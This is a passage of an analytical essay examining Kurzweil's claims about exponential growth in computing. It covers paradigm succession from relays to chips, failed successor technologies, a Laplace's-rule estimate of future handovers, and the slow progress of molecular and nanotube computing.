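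A physical limit would affect V = C₁·W, the assumption that price-performance is proportional to knowledge. When a technology nears its limit, engineers can keep learning about it without getting much more speed for the money. That knowledge may also be of little use for the technology that replaces it. Much of what engineers knew about holding a vacuum in a glass bulb, for example, did not help them make transistors.

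Even without ceilings, the result depends heavily on this assumption. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already used V for computer speed and W for "world knowledge", and tried several equations relating them. He began with V = e^W, on the grounds that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip design that doubles the speed together give a fourfold gain. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially even if computers don't help design computers. If computers produce all the knowledge instead, V becomes infinite at a definite date.

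Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But when he weakened the link to V = W², growth still became infinite in a finite time. It became an ordinary exponential only when V was proportional to W.

Kurzweil calls V = C₁·W a conservative assumption, and it does understate the effect of innovations that multiply one another. But it also keeps his model from running to infinity, which would happen if innovations multiplied and the tools loop stayed in place. If he let innovations multiply but dropped the loop, steady human effort could account for the exponential by itself.

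Sandberg describes the general case with the rule dX/dt = g·X^φ, where g is now just a growth constant. If φ is exactly 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If φ is above 1, it becomes infinite in finite time. If φ is below 1, it grows more slowly than an exponential; with φ = 1/2, it grows as the square of time. So a feedback loop alone does not imply exponential growth. Sandberg does not rule out the other values of φ. Even a rule that leads to infinity may describe growth well for a long time, until something outside the model intervenes.

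Kurzweil's equations require the price-performance of computing (V) and knowledge (W) to grow at the same rate. Figures in Jim Gray's *What Next?* allow a rough check. Gray put the doubling time of the underlying technology at 18 months, while the computing literature grew by about 15% a year and doubled every five years. If published papers measure knowledge, price-performance grew about tenfold with each doubling of knowledge, so the two were far from proportional. Papers are a crude measure, and much of what chipmakers know never appears in print, but Kurzweil offers no independent measure of W.

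### Who paid for transistors and chips?

The table above also shows a difficulty that every successor faces. Ten years before the new technology matches the old one, it delivers about 1/600 as much computing for the same money. Five years before, it delivers 1/35 as much. Nobody who only wants cheap calculations will buy it during those years, so patient investors or customers who value it for another reason have to fund its development.

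Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American company AT&T, built the first transistor in 1947 while looking for something better than the tubes and relays in telephone equipment. Kurzweil notes that radios then gave transistors a market where small size mattered. Tube computers were nowhere near a limit in 1947, only five years after the earliest one in Nordhaus's data.

The limit of tube computers can't have prompted the invention of the transistor, then, but it may have hastened the transistor's adoption in computers. The price data, however, show little sign that tubes had reached a limit. In the decade after 1945, when tubes were the leading technology, the price of computing fell by 45% a year, faster than in any later decade until 1985. A ten-year average could hide a stall of two or three years, so Kurzweil may be right that shrinking tubes had become impossible, but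 any stall was too short to noticeably slow the decade's rate.

The US Army wanted compact, light equipment, and its Micro-Module program tried to achieve this by stacking individual components into modules. According to Tuomi, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments created the first integrated circuit in 1959 in reaction to that program. Discrete transistors had entered computers only about three years earlier and were still improving, but each part took up space and needed its own connections.

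Space flight and a commercial gamble then helped bring the chip into wider use. In his 1965 article, Moore cited the Apollo moon program as a demonstration that integrated circuits could be as reliable as individual transistors. At the beginning of the 1960s, his Fairchild colleague Robert Noyce had promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make, expecting the cost to fall soon. How much the state contributed is disputed. Moore often said that the military was not an important driver of the industry after 1962, and the economic historians David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg agreed, crediting consumer chips instead. That still allows for a military role in the first few years, when the chip most needed customers who would pay for something other than cheap computing.

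In both cases the successor appeared while the old technology still had more than a decade of use ahead of it, and people developed the successor for purposes other than cheaper computing. This fits Kurzweil's remark that the next technology is generally in use in some niche before the old one reaches its limit, but it doesn't fit the idea that people invent the successor because the old technology has reached its limit. A weaker version of the research-pressure explanation still holds, in which money moves quickly to whichever alternative already exists when the old technology falters.

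The weaker version makes the timing of the next handover less certain, because that timing depends on whether a suitable alternative has already found buyers elsewhere. The number of candidates Kurzweil listed in 2001 partly answers this problem. They included nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon chips, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. With many lines of research under way, it would not matter if most of them failed.

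A foreseeable limit might also do more to encourage work on a successor now than it did in the 1940s and 1950s, when nobody was publishing forecasts of when vacuum tubes would fail. But the forecast date for the chip's limit kept moving later. Kurzweil recalled in 2006 that the first predictions had named 2002, and that Intel by then expected transistors to reach a few atoms in width by 2022. His own essay had given 2019 at the latest. A successor has to beat the chips available when it is ready, so each postponement of the limit makes investing in one less attractive.

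### Markets that came from outside

In 2002 Tuomi instead attributed the chip industry's growth to "very special economic conditions", in which inventions made elsewhere repeatedly created demand for whatever the chipmakers could produce.

His main evidence comes from a paper that Moore published in 1979. Between 1965 and 1968 manufacturers could not make products as complex as their technology allowed. One obstacle was packaging, because a complicated chip needs many wires to the outside and the available packages limited how many it could have. The other was design, because more complex chips were more specialised, so fewer customers wanted the same one. Moore remembered discussions about how to design, make and test several hundred new types of part every week, in batches of only 10 to 100 each.

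The electronic calculator and the memory chip ended this crisis. A calculator needed just four chips with about 40 pins each, and it sold in numbers large enough to cover the cost of designing them. Memory chips were easy to design, and every computer could use the same ones. Moore wrote that the industry had got around its earlier problems by finding other markets, rather than solving them. The microprocessor later took this approach further because it was a general-purpose chip, so the people who wrote software for it bore much of the cost of adapting it to each use.

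Tuomi thought new uses for chips had rescued the industry several times in this way. Digital clocks and calculators came first, then minicomputers and mainframes. In the mid-1980s, hardly any chipmaker could turn a profit, and Intel abandoned its memory business to avoid spending $400 million on new factories. The IBM personal computer and Microsoft's software revived demand, as the World Wide Web did in the mid-1990s. Software also used up much of the new speed, which gave people a reason to replace their machines. Moore remarked that many tasks took longer on his 196-megahertz Pentium running Windows 95 than they had on an older 60-megahertz computer running Windows 3.1.

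On this account, growth could have faltered at several points for reasons unrelated to the size of atoms. The crisis of the 1960s happened in the early years of the integrated circuit, when the physical limit was decades away. Neither an S-curve with a single ceiling nor Kurzweil's equations include such obstacles, since in his equations spending grows exponentially.

Tuomi also cites the economist Robert Gordon, who suggested that prices may fall quickly because extra computing power is worth less and less to buyers. Manufacturers then have to offer much better chips at lower prices each year to keep people buying. If so, falling prices are partly a result of a market close to saturation. Computing's growing share of the capital stock counts against Gordon's argument for the period up to 2000, but the possibility matters for any forecast because the money loop fails if demand runs out.

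Kurzweil had an answer to objections like Tuomi's in his 2001 essay, which counted changing markets among the resources that technological evolution draws on. He also wrote that every point on his growth curves stands for "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". In his view, calculators, personal computers and the Web would be examples of how the process works rather than accidents.

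The calculator gives this reply some support. A pocket calculator built around four chips became possible only because chips had become cheap, so the industry's progress helped create the market that paid for more progress. The reply explains timing less well, because cheap chips make new uses likely but don't determine when they will appear or how large they will be. Nordhaus's figures suggest that rescues did not always restore the old pace, since the price of computing fell more slowly in the two decades after 1965 than in the two before. Tuomi was gloomier, and expected the special conditions to end as computing came to account for more than a couple of percent of national economies.

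### A target that the industry set itself

Another explanation is that growth was regular because companies had agreed on how fast it should be. In the 1990s the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described such technological trends as self-fulfilling prophecies. If engineers and investors believe that chips will improve at a certain rate, they plan for that rate and pay for the work it requires, and a company that doubts it falls behind. In 2001 Kurzweil quoted Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, calling Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", and Kurzweil asked whether something more profound lay behind it.

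Noyce's pricing shows how such a belief can be self-fulfilling. A company that sells chips below cost, expecting costs to fall, attracts more customers. It then makes more chips, learns how to make them cheaply, and gets the lower costs it had counted on. Tuomi reports that the industry came to take this practice for granted and kept "falling forward", hoping that Moore's law would rescue it.

The industry later wrote its expectations down in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which a worldwide group of experts drew up by consensus. The 2001 edition set out what chips should look like through 2016. A shared timetable is valuable because a new generation of chips needs new materials, machines and design software, all ready at about the same time. A supplier who knows the date can invest with less fear that its customers will not be ready.

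Tuomi doubted that Moore's law had driven anything, citing transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors. The number doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 processor, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. If the companies were all aiming at one rate, they kept missing it. The target was also unclear, because the 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years.

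These figures are strong evidence against a precise target, but weaker evidence against the idea that expectations sustained investment. Memory chips, which grew faster than microprocessors, may have been closer to what the planners had in mind.

Whatever effect Moore's law had on chips as a target, it can't explain the growth that came before it. Moore published his forecast in 1965, and people began to call it a law about a decade later, but the fast growth in Nordhaus's data began twenty years before the forecast. Something broader must have caused that earlier growth. Kurzweil's loops are candidates, as are the military budgets of the Second World War and the Cold War.

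MacKenzie's explanation also bears on paradigm succession, because a target for the number of components on a silicon chip directs money towards fitting more components on silicon chips. This extends the life of the old technology and can leave less money for the alternatives, which are still hundreds of times worse value when planners set their budgets. In 2001 the roadmap's experts wrote that most known technological capabilities would approach or reach their limits within 10 to 15 years, but their basic assumption was still that Moore's law would continue, perhaps at a slower pace.

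## Were the five paradigms picked after the fact?

The causes Kurzweil proposed don't determine when the next paradigm will take over. His confidence that it will do so in time therefore rests largely on the historical record, in which computing kept improving through four changes of paradigm.

Critics can accept every price on his chart and still doubt that record. Kurzweil drew up his list in the 1990s, after the winning technologies were known, so no failed technology would have been included. He also gave no rule for what counts as a paradigm, so he could draw the boundaries wherever they suited his argument. If both complaints are right, the score of four out of four results from how he made the list and is not evidence about the next handover.

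In *New Dark Age*, the writer James Bridle argues that computing is especially prone to "justificatory histories" that make its development look inevitable. Bridle's example is a 2010 talk by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. The talk moves from his parents' work on an early commercial computer, through the transistors he soldered as a boy, to the Web, as if each step had been leading there. Bridle goes on to discuss Moore's law, not Kurzweil's list, but the same doubt applies to any history that starts from the technology that succeeded and works backwards.

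### What counts as a paradigm?

Kurzweil defined a paradigm in 2001 as "a method or approach to solving a problem", giving the example of shrinking the transistors on an integrated circuit. Almost any engineering idea fits that definition. In the same essay he applied the word to the appearance of living cells, and he used "innovation" as another name for a paradigm shift. Yet his list for computing leaves out most innovations. Pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last, counts only as an improvement in computer design. The list also omits the stored program, which lets a computer keep its instructions in the same memory as its data, though Nordhaus named it among the causes of the break in the 1940s.

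Kurzweil hedged the number, writing of "at least five" paradigms and "at least four" handovers. That leaves room to add more, but the definition doesn't show where to stop.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay is inconsistent about even the first paradigm, calling the 1890 census machines "mechanical" in one passage and "electromechanical" in another. According to *The Progress of Computing*, an operator pressed a grid of metal pins onto a punched card, and each pin that passed through a hole completed an electrical circuit that advanced a mechanical counter. "Electromechanical" is therefore the better word, but it fits relays, the next paradigm, equally well.

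### Why are relays a separate entry?

Kurzweil's first paradigm, electromechanical computing, overlaps with his second, relays. A relay is an electromechanical device, because an electromagnet moves its metal contacts. Herman Hollerith's census machines, which Kurzweil places at the start of the first paradigm, used relays to count combinations of characteristics, such as people who were both female and foreign-born.

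The two groups of machines represent numbers differently. In an ordinary electromechanical calculator, the position of a wheel represents a digit, and a motor or magnet has to turn the wheel to change the digit. A relay calculator represents numbers as patterns of open and closed switches, as electronic computers do. That makes relays important in the history of computer logic, but they did little for speed. The Harvard Mark I, a calculator of wheels and relays that IBM finished in 1944, took about a third of a second to add two numbers. The Z3, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse built from relays in 1941, took about 0.8 seconds. ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer of 1946, could do 5,000 additions per second.

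Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* has four stages: mechanical and electromechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, and integrated circuits. It has no relay stage, so it has three transitions where Kurzweil has four. Moravec also described the same history by what moves inside the machine, first gears, then small electrical contacts, then bunches of electrons. By that description, the last change in operating principle came during the Second World War, and everything from the first tube computer to the latest chip belongs to one stage.

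Nordhaus agrees with Kurzweil in listing relays separately, but in his data the older electromechanical machines outlived their supposed successors by six years.

Kurzweil's dates make relays look more like a full stage than they were. In his contribution to *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he puts the arrival of relay computers in 1942 and that of vacuum tubes in 1952, the year a tube computer predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS. This gives relays a decade of their own. But the earliest tube machine in Nordhaus's data also dates from 1942, and by 1952 tube computers had been in regular use for several years.

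### Turing, Robinson and Enigma

Kurzweil's example of a relay computer is "Turing's relay-based 'Robinson' machine that cracked the Nazi enigma code". This description combines two different machines, according to histories of Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre where the mathematician Alan Turing worked during the war.

The machine Turing designed to break Enigma was the Bombe. Enigma was a cipher machine that scrambled each letter through a set of rotating wheels, and the German armed forces changed its settings daily. Codebreakers guessed a phrase a message probably contained, and the Bombe ran through the possible wheel positions on its own rotating drums, stopping wherever the guess led to no contradiction. Turing built on earlier work by Polish codebreakers, and his colleague Gordon Welchman made an important improvement. The first Bombe reached Bletchley in March 1940.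 The Bombe contained relays, but it was an electromechanical machine with thousands of moving contacts, and it did no arithmetic.

The Heath Robinson, built for the mathematician Max Newman, arrived in June 1943. It attacked a different cipher, which the German high command used for teleprinter messages, by comparing two loops of punched paper tape at high speed and counting how often they agreed. It used vacuum tubes for its fast logic and relays for slower counting, so "relay-based" is at best half right. Its tapes were hard to keep in step, and the engineer Tommy Flowers designed Colossus, a machine with about 1,600 tubes that was at work at Bletchley by February 1944.

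Kurzweil could have chosen a sound example of a relay computer, such as George Stibitz's calculator at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was running by January 1940, or Zuse's Z3, which followed in 1941. The mistake still matters for his claim that one paradigm succeeded another, because the machine he chose to represent relays was already partly electronic, and an almost entirely electronic machine joined it about eight months later. At Bletchley, relays and tubes came into use as parts of the same effort, with no separate period in which relays drove progress and then reached their limits.

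### Two kinds of transistor, and a handover that Kurzweil left out

A transistor on a chip works the same way as a transistor in its own metal can, but in about 1960 manufacturers changed how they made and connected them. Kurzweil had good reason to start a new paradigm there, because he measures price-performance, and printing a whole circuit at once removed the cost of making each part separately and wiring it by hand. Nordhaus started his new category later, with the microprocessor, so he apparently groups computers built from simpler chips with transistor computers.

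If a cheaper way of making transistors counts as a new paradigm, a different kind of transistor should count at least as much. Early chips for mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments used, had bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. The fast bipolar circuits in these machines drew current all the time. In a field-effect transistor, the voltage on an insulated electrode opens or closes a channel in the silicon, and keeping it open or closed takes almost no current. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits pair two opposite types of field-effect transistor so that one of each pair is always off, and current flows mainly during switching.

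As engineers packed bipolar circuits more tightly, the heat became harder to remove. From the early 1980s, IBM's largest mainframes used a metal piston pressed against each chip to carry its heat to a water-cooled plate. IBM introduced its last big bipolar family in 1990 and began selling CMOS mainframes in 1994. The first CMOS processors were much slower than the bipolar ones they replaced, and IBM made up part of the difference by putting more of them in each machine. Meanwhile, its rival Hitachi sold a faster mainframe that still used some bipolar circuits. By 1998, IBM's CMOS processors had overtaken its last bipolar generation.

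This episode fits Kurzweil's theory better than some of the transitions he counts. Heat, a physical limit, stopped the leading technology. Its successor, CMOS, had developed in other markets, first in battery-powered watches and later in personal computers. Computing kept getting cheaper throughout. Yet in 2001 Kurzweil mentioned CMOS only as "a circuit advance", one of several improvements that multiply a computer's speed.

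Leaving it out weakened his case, so the omission is much better evidence that he had no rule for choosing entries than that he chose them to fit the theory. He also left out the changes that carried chips past their supposed limit in the 1970s. Moravec lists shorter-wavelength light, a more precise way of implanting impurities, lower voltages, better insulators and new transistor designs, among other things. Any of these could count as a new approach under Kurzweil's definition.

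### Counting by a fixed rule

One way to test the list is to choose a rule before counting the paradigms. Suppose a new paradigm begins whenever the main switch in computers starts to work on a different physical principle. Tabulators and relay machines then belong together, because both use electromagnets to move metal parts. Vacuum tubes come next, then bipolar transistors, whether separate or on a chip, and then field-effect transistors. That makes four paradigms and three transitions between them.

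A rule based on how computers are manufactured gives two paradigms instead of five, with a single transition between them. Until about 1960 people built computers by wiring together parts made one at a time, and since then they have printed many parts in one piece.

| Way of counting | Paradigms since 1890 | Number | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Electromechanical, relays, tubes, discrete transistors, integrated circuits | 5 | 4 |
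| Moravec | Mechanical and electromechanical, tubes, transistors, integrated circuits | 4 | 3 |
| Nordhaus, without hand calculation | Mechanical, electromechanical, relays, tubes, transistors, microprocessors | 6 | 5 |
| How the switch works | Moving metal parts, tubes, bipolar transistors, field-effect transistors | 4 | 3 |
| How makers assemble the switches | Separate parts, printed chips | 2 | 1 |
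| Either change counts | Moving metal parts, tubes, discrete transistors, bipolar chips, field-effect chips | 5 | 4 |

Applying both rules, as in the last row, again gives five paradigms, but not Kurzweil's five. Relays merge into the first entry, and the chip splits into two entries. So he can defend the number only with a different list and a rule he did not state.

The choice of rule also affects what would count as the sixth paradigm. Three-dimensional silicon chips, one of Kurzweil's candidates in 2001, would be a new way of assembling switches. But if engineers stacked ordinary field-effect transistors in layers, the switch would stay the same. Kurzweil's transitions from relays to tubes and from tubes to transistors changed the switch. Only one of his four transitions, from discrete transistors to chips, resembles the move from flat chips to stacked ones and so serves as a precedent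 for that kind of successor.

### The candidates that failed

The headline above Kurzweil's chart calls Moore's law "the fifth paradigm to provide exponential growth", so a technology had to succeed to be on the list. Several technologies that are not on it attracted money and talented engineers before 2000, and some went on sale.

In 1954 Eiichi Goto, a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, invented the parametron, a circuit built around small magnetic cores. It represented 0 and 1 by oscillating in one of two opposite phases. Parametrons were cheaper and more reliable than vacuum tubes, and several Japanese companies sold computers made from them in the late 1950s. But they were slow and used a lot of power, and transistors had displaced them by the mid-1960s. For a few years in Japan, the vacuum tube had two possible successors, but Kurzweil's five paradigms include only the transistor.

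Superconductors, which carry current without resistance when cold enough, led to two more failures. In the mid-1950s, Dudley Buck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the cryotron, a switch in which a magnetic field turned a wire's superconductivity on and off. It had to sit in liquid helium, and integrated circuits overtook it before anyone sold a computer that used it. IBM then worked on the Josephson junction, a much faster switch made of two superconductors with a very thin barrier between them, based on an effect the British physicist Brian Josephson had predicted in 1962. IBM ended its large project to build a computer from these junctions in 1983. Its engineers had struggled to make a fast enough memory chip, and silicon had improved so much that the expected advantage no longer justified the cost and the cooling.

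Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose gallium arsenide for the Cray-3 because electrons move faster in it than in silicon. His company delivered one Cray-3, to an American atmospheric research centre, in 1993 and went bankrupt in 1995.

Magnetic bubble memory, developed at Bell Laboratories in the late 1960s, was a candidate to replace disks and some memory chips. It stored data in tiny magnetised regions that moved through a thin film and kept the data when the power was off. Texas Instruments had a product by 1977, and Intel offered a chip that stored a million bits in 1979. Memory chips and disks became cheaper so quickly that Texas Instruments and several others left the business in 1981, and the technology survived mainly in equipment that had to withstand dust and shock. As a storage device, it could not have appeared on a chart of calculations per second, but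 Kurzweil gave memory its own chart in the 2001 essay. The heading there names vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. It omits bubble memory and also magnetic cores, the main memory of most computers from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s.

The list's starting date has a similar effect. Nordhaus begins his mechanical stage in about 1623 and estimates that people built fewer than 100 working calculating machines before 1800. The arithmometer, a French machine patented in 1820, was the first calculator to sell in large numbers, and makers had produced only about 500 by 1865. A list that began with mechanical calculators would open with more than two centuries in which a new technology did not produce rapid growth.

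The parametron lost to the transistor, and the Josephson computer, the Cray-3 and bubble memory lost to technologies that were still improving, so these failures do not show that computing stops improving when a successor fails. They do count against the idea that money reliably produces a successor, since IBM had money and worked on Josephson junctions for well over a decade.

Kurzweil needs only one candidate technology to succeed. If ten technologies each had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The real candidates' chances were linked, because improving silicon beat most of them. This partly helps Kurzweil, since later candidates will no longer have to outpace silicon's improvements once those stop. But a technology that wins because silicon has stalled may be only slightly better than silicon, and Kurzweil's forecast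 requires a large gain.

### Four out of four

A simple calculation shows how much the missing failures matter. Let p be the chance that a successor takes over when a paradigm nears its limit, and suppose that nobody has any idea beforehand whether p is high or low, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that after s successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next trial is

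(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After four successful handovers in four, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 5/6, or 83%, that the next one will succeed. If each handover succeeds with probability p, four in a row succeed with probability p⁴. High values of p therefore fit the record better than low ones, and averaging all values of p, weighted by p⁴, gives 5/6.

The forecast ranges from 67% to 86% depending on how the paradigms are counted, so disputing only the boundaries between them doesn't weaken it much. Moravec's three handovers give 4/5, Nordhaus's five give 6/7, and the single handover in the manufacturing rule gives 2/3.

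Selection is a bigger problem. If a failed handover could never have entered the list, the probability of seeing four successes out of four would be 1 instead of p⁴, whether p was 0.9 or 0.1. The record would then give no reason to prefer a high p to a low one, so the estimate would stay at 1/2, as it was before considering the history.

Most real situations lie between these extremes. Let q be the chance that a failed handover would have made it onto the list. Among the handovers on the list, the share of successes would then be

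p / (p + q(1 − p))

and the probability of four successes is this fraction to the fourth power. If q is 1/2, the estimate for the next handover is 78%. If q is 1/10, it is 65%. So the selection effect has to be severe before it takes away most of the evidence, and the critics' argument depends on what a failed handover would have looked like.

A failed candidate, such as the Josephson computer, is easy to miss because computing kept improving without it. A failed handover in Kurzweil's sense would be a period of years in which the old technology had stopped improving and nothing had replaced it. A long stall of this kind would show up in the price of computing, whatever historians called the technologies, so q should be close to 1 for it. A pause of two or three years might not show up in Nordhaus's ten-year averages.

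Even without any selection, 5/6 is too high. Only the last two handovers came when rapid growth was already under way, and Laplace's rule gives 3/4 for two successes in two trials. The rule also assumes that every handover has the same chance of success. There is little reason to think that replacing vacuum tubes in the 1950s was as hard as replacing silicon chips whose features are a few atoms wide.

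### How far can the data answer the charge?

Kurzweil's best reply is that price-performance data don't depend on where anyone draws the boundaries between paradigms. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade rates, for example, would be the same if he had never divided the machines into stages. According to *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus found little documentation and some inaccuracies in Moravec's figures, and set out to verify them all from original sources.

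This settles the matter for the period after 1945, because computing became cheaper very quickly through every change of hardware, and no choice of labels could have produced that result. The data are less helpful for the earlier period. Moravec estimates that machines became a thousand times faster than hand calculation between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus puts the best prewar machines at 10 to 100 times the speed of hand calculation. Kurzweil's first paradigm falls almost entirely within those years.

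A description made afterwards can still be true. Geologists named the Jurassic period some 145 million years after it ended, and its boundaries are useful because they match changes in fossils that anyone can check. Some of Kurzweil's boundaries can also be checked against independent evidence. Moravec and Nordhaus both separate tubes from transistors, and in the 1960s computer makers were already calling tube machines the first generation, transistor machines the second and machines with integrated circuitry the third. Kurzweil did not invent those divisions to support a forecast. He named his sixth paradigm before it happened, so events can show whether he was right.

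The price data alone support only a simpler argument, that computing has been getting cheaper for decades and will probably continue to do so. Kurzweil needs a stronger argument because he accepts that the present technology has a physical limit. He cites past shifts from one technology to the next as evidence that growth continues past such limits, but a shift is evidence of this only if the older technology had reached its limit.

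The best case for that purpose is the bipolar mainframe, which Kurzweil left out. Heat stopped it, and a successor took over. But the successor was another kind of silicon transistor, which chipmakers were already producing by the million, and IBM still needed about four years to regain the speed it had given up.

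## Did three-dimensional molecular computing replace flat silicon chips?

Kurzweil named his sixth paradigm in 2001, when flat chips were still improving fast. Molecular computing has not taken over since then. Nobody sells a processor made of nanotubes or single-molecule switches, and the most advanced chips still use silicon transistors. Chipmakers have moved into the third dimension, though, by standing transistors on edge, stacking memory cells in hundreds of layers and bonding finished chips on top of one another. How far this fulfills Kurzweil's prediction depends on what he meant by the sixth paradigm, which he described differently over time.

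### The predictions and their dates

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end during the 2010s. His first example of a successor was the carbon nanotube, a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a seamless tube about a nanometre wide. He estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuits could match the computing power of a million human brains.

In his talk *The Singularity*, Kurzweil defined the sixth paradigm more loosely, as "massively parallel computing in three dimensions", and expected it in fifteen or twenty years. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) thought computing would reach the molecular and "ultimately the subatomic level". In a talk that Edge published at about that time, he expected the move to the third dimension in 10 or 15 years. He said that many computer scientists had doubted molecular computing in 1999, but that there was now "a universal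 belief" that it was feasible and would arrive well before Moore's law ran out.

The list of candidate technologies also changed. The 2001 essay includes DNA computing and quantum computing among the successors. In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil called them "the wrong list". Both reappear in the sixth-paradigm section of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), along with computing with light and with the spin of electrons, although Kurzweil calls nanotubes "still the best bet" in a heading. He thought then that flat chips had more than a decade left and expected them to be replaced before 2020.

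Kurzweil (2007) told an audience that Intel's engineers were "quite confident" of the sixth paradigm and that a nanotube-based circuit would reach the market the following year. In a 2004 blog post, *Transcending Moore's Law with Molecular Electronics*, the venture capitalist Jurvetson predicted that within 25 years silicon transistors would be as obsolete as the vacuum tube.

| Year | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
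|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Three-dimensional circuits replace flat chips | 2010s | Flat processors still led in 2019 |
| About 2001 | Massively parallel computing in three dimensions | 2016–2021 | Parallel processors spread, but with one main layer of transistors |
| About 2002 | Computing moves into the third dimension | 2012–2017 | Flash memory did in 2013; processors did not |
| 2004 | Silicon transistors become obsolete (Jurvetson) | About 2029 | Silicon still dominates |
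| 2005 | Molecular computing takes over | Before 2020 | It did not |
| 2007 | A nanotube circuit goes on sale | 2008 | None did |

Heat is another obstacle to Kurzweil's cubic inch, and none of these dates allow for it. Its estimated capacity of a million brains, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, comes to 2 × 10²² calculations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple multiplications and additions per second on 700 watts. At that efficiency the cubic inch would draw about 14 gigawatts, the output of some 14 large nuclear reactors. Circuits a thousand times more efficient would still have to shed 14 megawatts. Jurvetson wrote in 2004 that transistors were not stacked into solid volumes partly because the silicon would melt. He expected molecular devices to need far less power, so the prediction depends on efficiency as much as on size.

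### Molecular switches

Researchers hoped to compute with molecules long before Kurzweil made his forecast. In *The Long History of Molecular Electronics*, the historians Hyungsub Choi and Cyrus Mody (2009) trace the idea from a Westinghouse programme for the US Air Force in the late 1950s, through IBM in the 1970s and the Naval Research Laboratory in the 1980s, to the nanotechnology of the 1990s. In 1974 Arieh Aviram of IBM and the chemist Mark Ratner worked out in theory how a single molecule could pass current more easily in one direction than in the other. Chemists at the time could not test this because they had no way to attach wires to a single molecule.

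By 1999 a group from Hewlett-Packard and the University of California, Los Angeles, had built switches from a layer one molecule thick, sandwiched between crossing wires. The best-known design used rotaxanes, molecules in which a ring is threaded on a rod. The rod has bulky ends that stop the ring from sliding off and two places where the ring tends to rest. A voltage pulse moves the ring between them, which changes how well the molecule conducts. A smaller voltage can then read the state without disturbing it, so each crossing of two wires stores one bit.

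In 2007 researchers in California used this design to build a 160,000-bit memory. Its density was 100 billion bits per square centimetre, which the industry did not expect ordinary memory chips to reach until about 2020. Many of the bits did not work, so the team had to test the array, record the faulty crossings and write software that avoided them. The working switches wore out after a small number of cycles.

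Much of the trouble came from the contacts between the molecules and the metal electrodes. An electrode is rough on the scale of a molecule, so identical molecules can conduct very differently depending on which metal atoms they touch. Metal can also grow through the thin molecular layer and form a filament that itself switches on and off. Hewlett-Packard's researchers found evidence of this kind of switching in 2004, when they looked at where the current flowed. Their work on molecules led them to the memristor, a switch made of metal oxide rather than molecules, which the company announced in 2008. According to Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip*, from the mid-2010s, Hewlett-Packard then designed a new kind of computer around the memristor, called the Machine.

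Some of the evidence that encouraged people in 2001 and 2002 was fraudulent. In April 2002, Kurzweil Library's *Internet Insight* (2002) reported that Lucent Technologies and IBM had already made molecular-scale computing elements. Lucent's claim came from Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at its Bell Laboratories, who had announced transistors made from a single layer of molecules and from individual molecules. Within weeks, other physicists noticed that his graphs for different devices contained identical random noise. A committee reported in September 2002 that he had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and Bell Laboratories dismissed him. *Science* and *Nature* later withdrew more than a dozen of his papers.

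In the same item, Kurzweil cited "major strides" in three-dimensional nanotube circuits over the previous year. Nanotube circuits had advanced, but they were not three-dimensional. The ones IBM reported in 2001 lay flat on a wafer.

### How a nanotube transistor works, and what held it back

A nanotube transistor is a field-effect transistor in which a nanotube replaces the silicon channel. The tube bridges two metal contacts, and an insulated electrode called the gate runs across it and opens or closes the channel. Because the tube is only about a nanometre thick, the whole channel is close to the gate, so the gate can shut off the current even when the channel is very short. Electrons also pass through a short nanotube with little scattering.

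In the mid-2010s, IBM's director of physical sciences, Supratik Guha, told Scientific American that nanotubes scaled down to about 10 nanometres outperformed every other device. Based on simulations of whole computing systems, his group expected perhaps a fivefold improvement over silicon in performance or energy efficiency. That is about 2.3 doublings, which would keep Kurzweil's curve going for less than five years at a rate of one doubling every two years.

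Even this gain depended on solving several manufacturing problems, the first of which was sorting the tubes. The angle at which the carbon sheet rolls up determines whether a tube conducts like a metal or can switch like silicon. Two whole numbers, n and m, describe the roll by counting steps along two directions of the carbon lattice. If n − m is divisible by 3, the tube is metallic, or so nearly metallic that the gate can't turn it off. About a third of the tubes in a random batch are therefore useless as switches. A transistor made from ten random tubes has a (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, chance of containing no metallic ones.

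Purifying the tubes helps, but chips contain so many transistors that the tubes must be extremely pure. A billion transistors with ten tubes each need ten billion tubes, and if 99.99% of these are semiconducting, a million metallic tubes remain. In 2001 IBM destroyed the metallic tubes by setting the gate to turn off the semiconducting ones and then passing a current large enough to burn out the rest. This works for a small array, but it is hard to apply to a finished circuit because the transistors are connected to one another.

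Engineers also have to lay billions of tubes in parallel rows a few nanometres apart, with few gaps and crossings, using equipment that chip factories already use. The resistance where metal meets nanotube also rises as the contact gets shorter. In 2015 IBM avoided this by making molybdenum react with the cut ends of the tube, so that the resistance no longer depended on the contact's length. Guha thought nanotubes could succeed silicon only if the industry solved all these problems within two or three years, which it did not do.

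### From 178 transistors to a stacked chip

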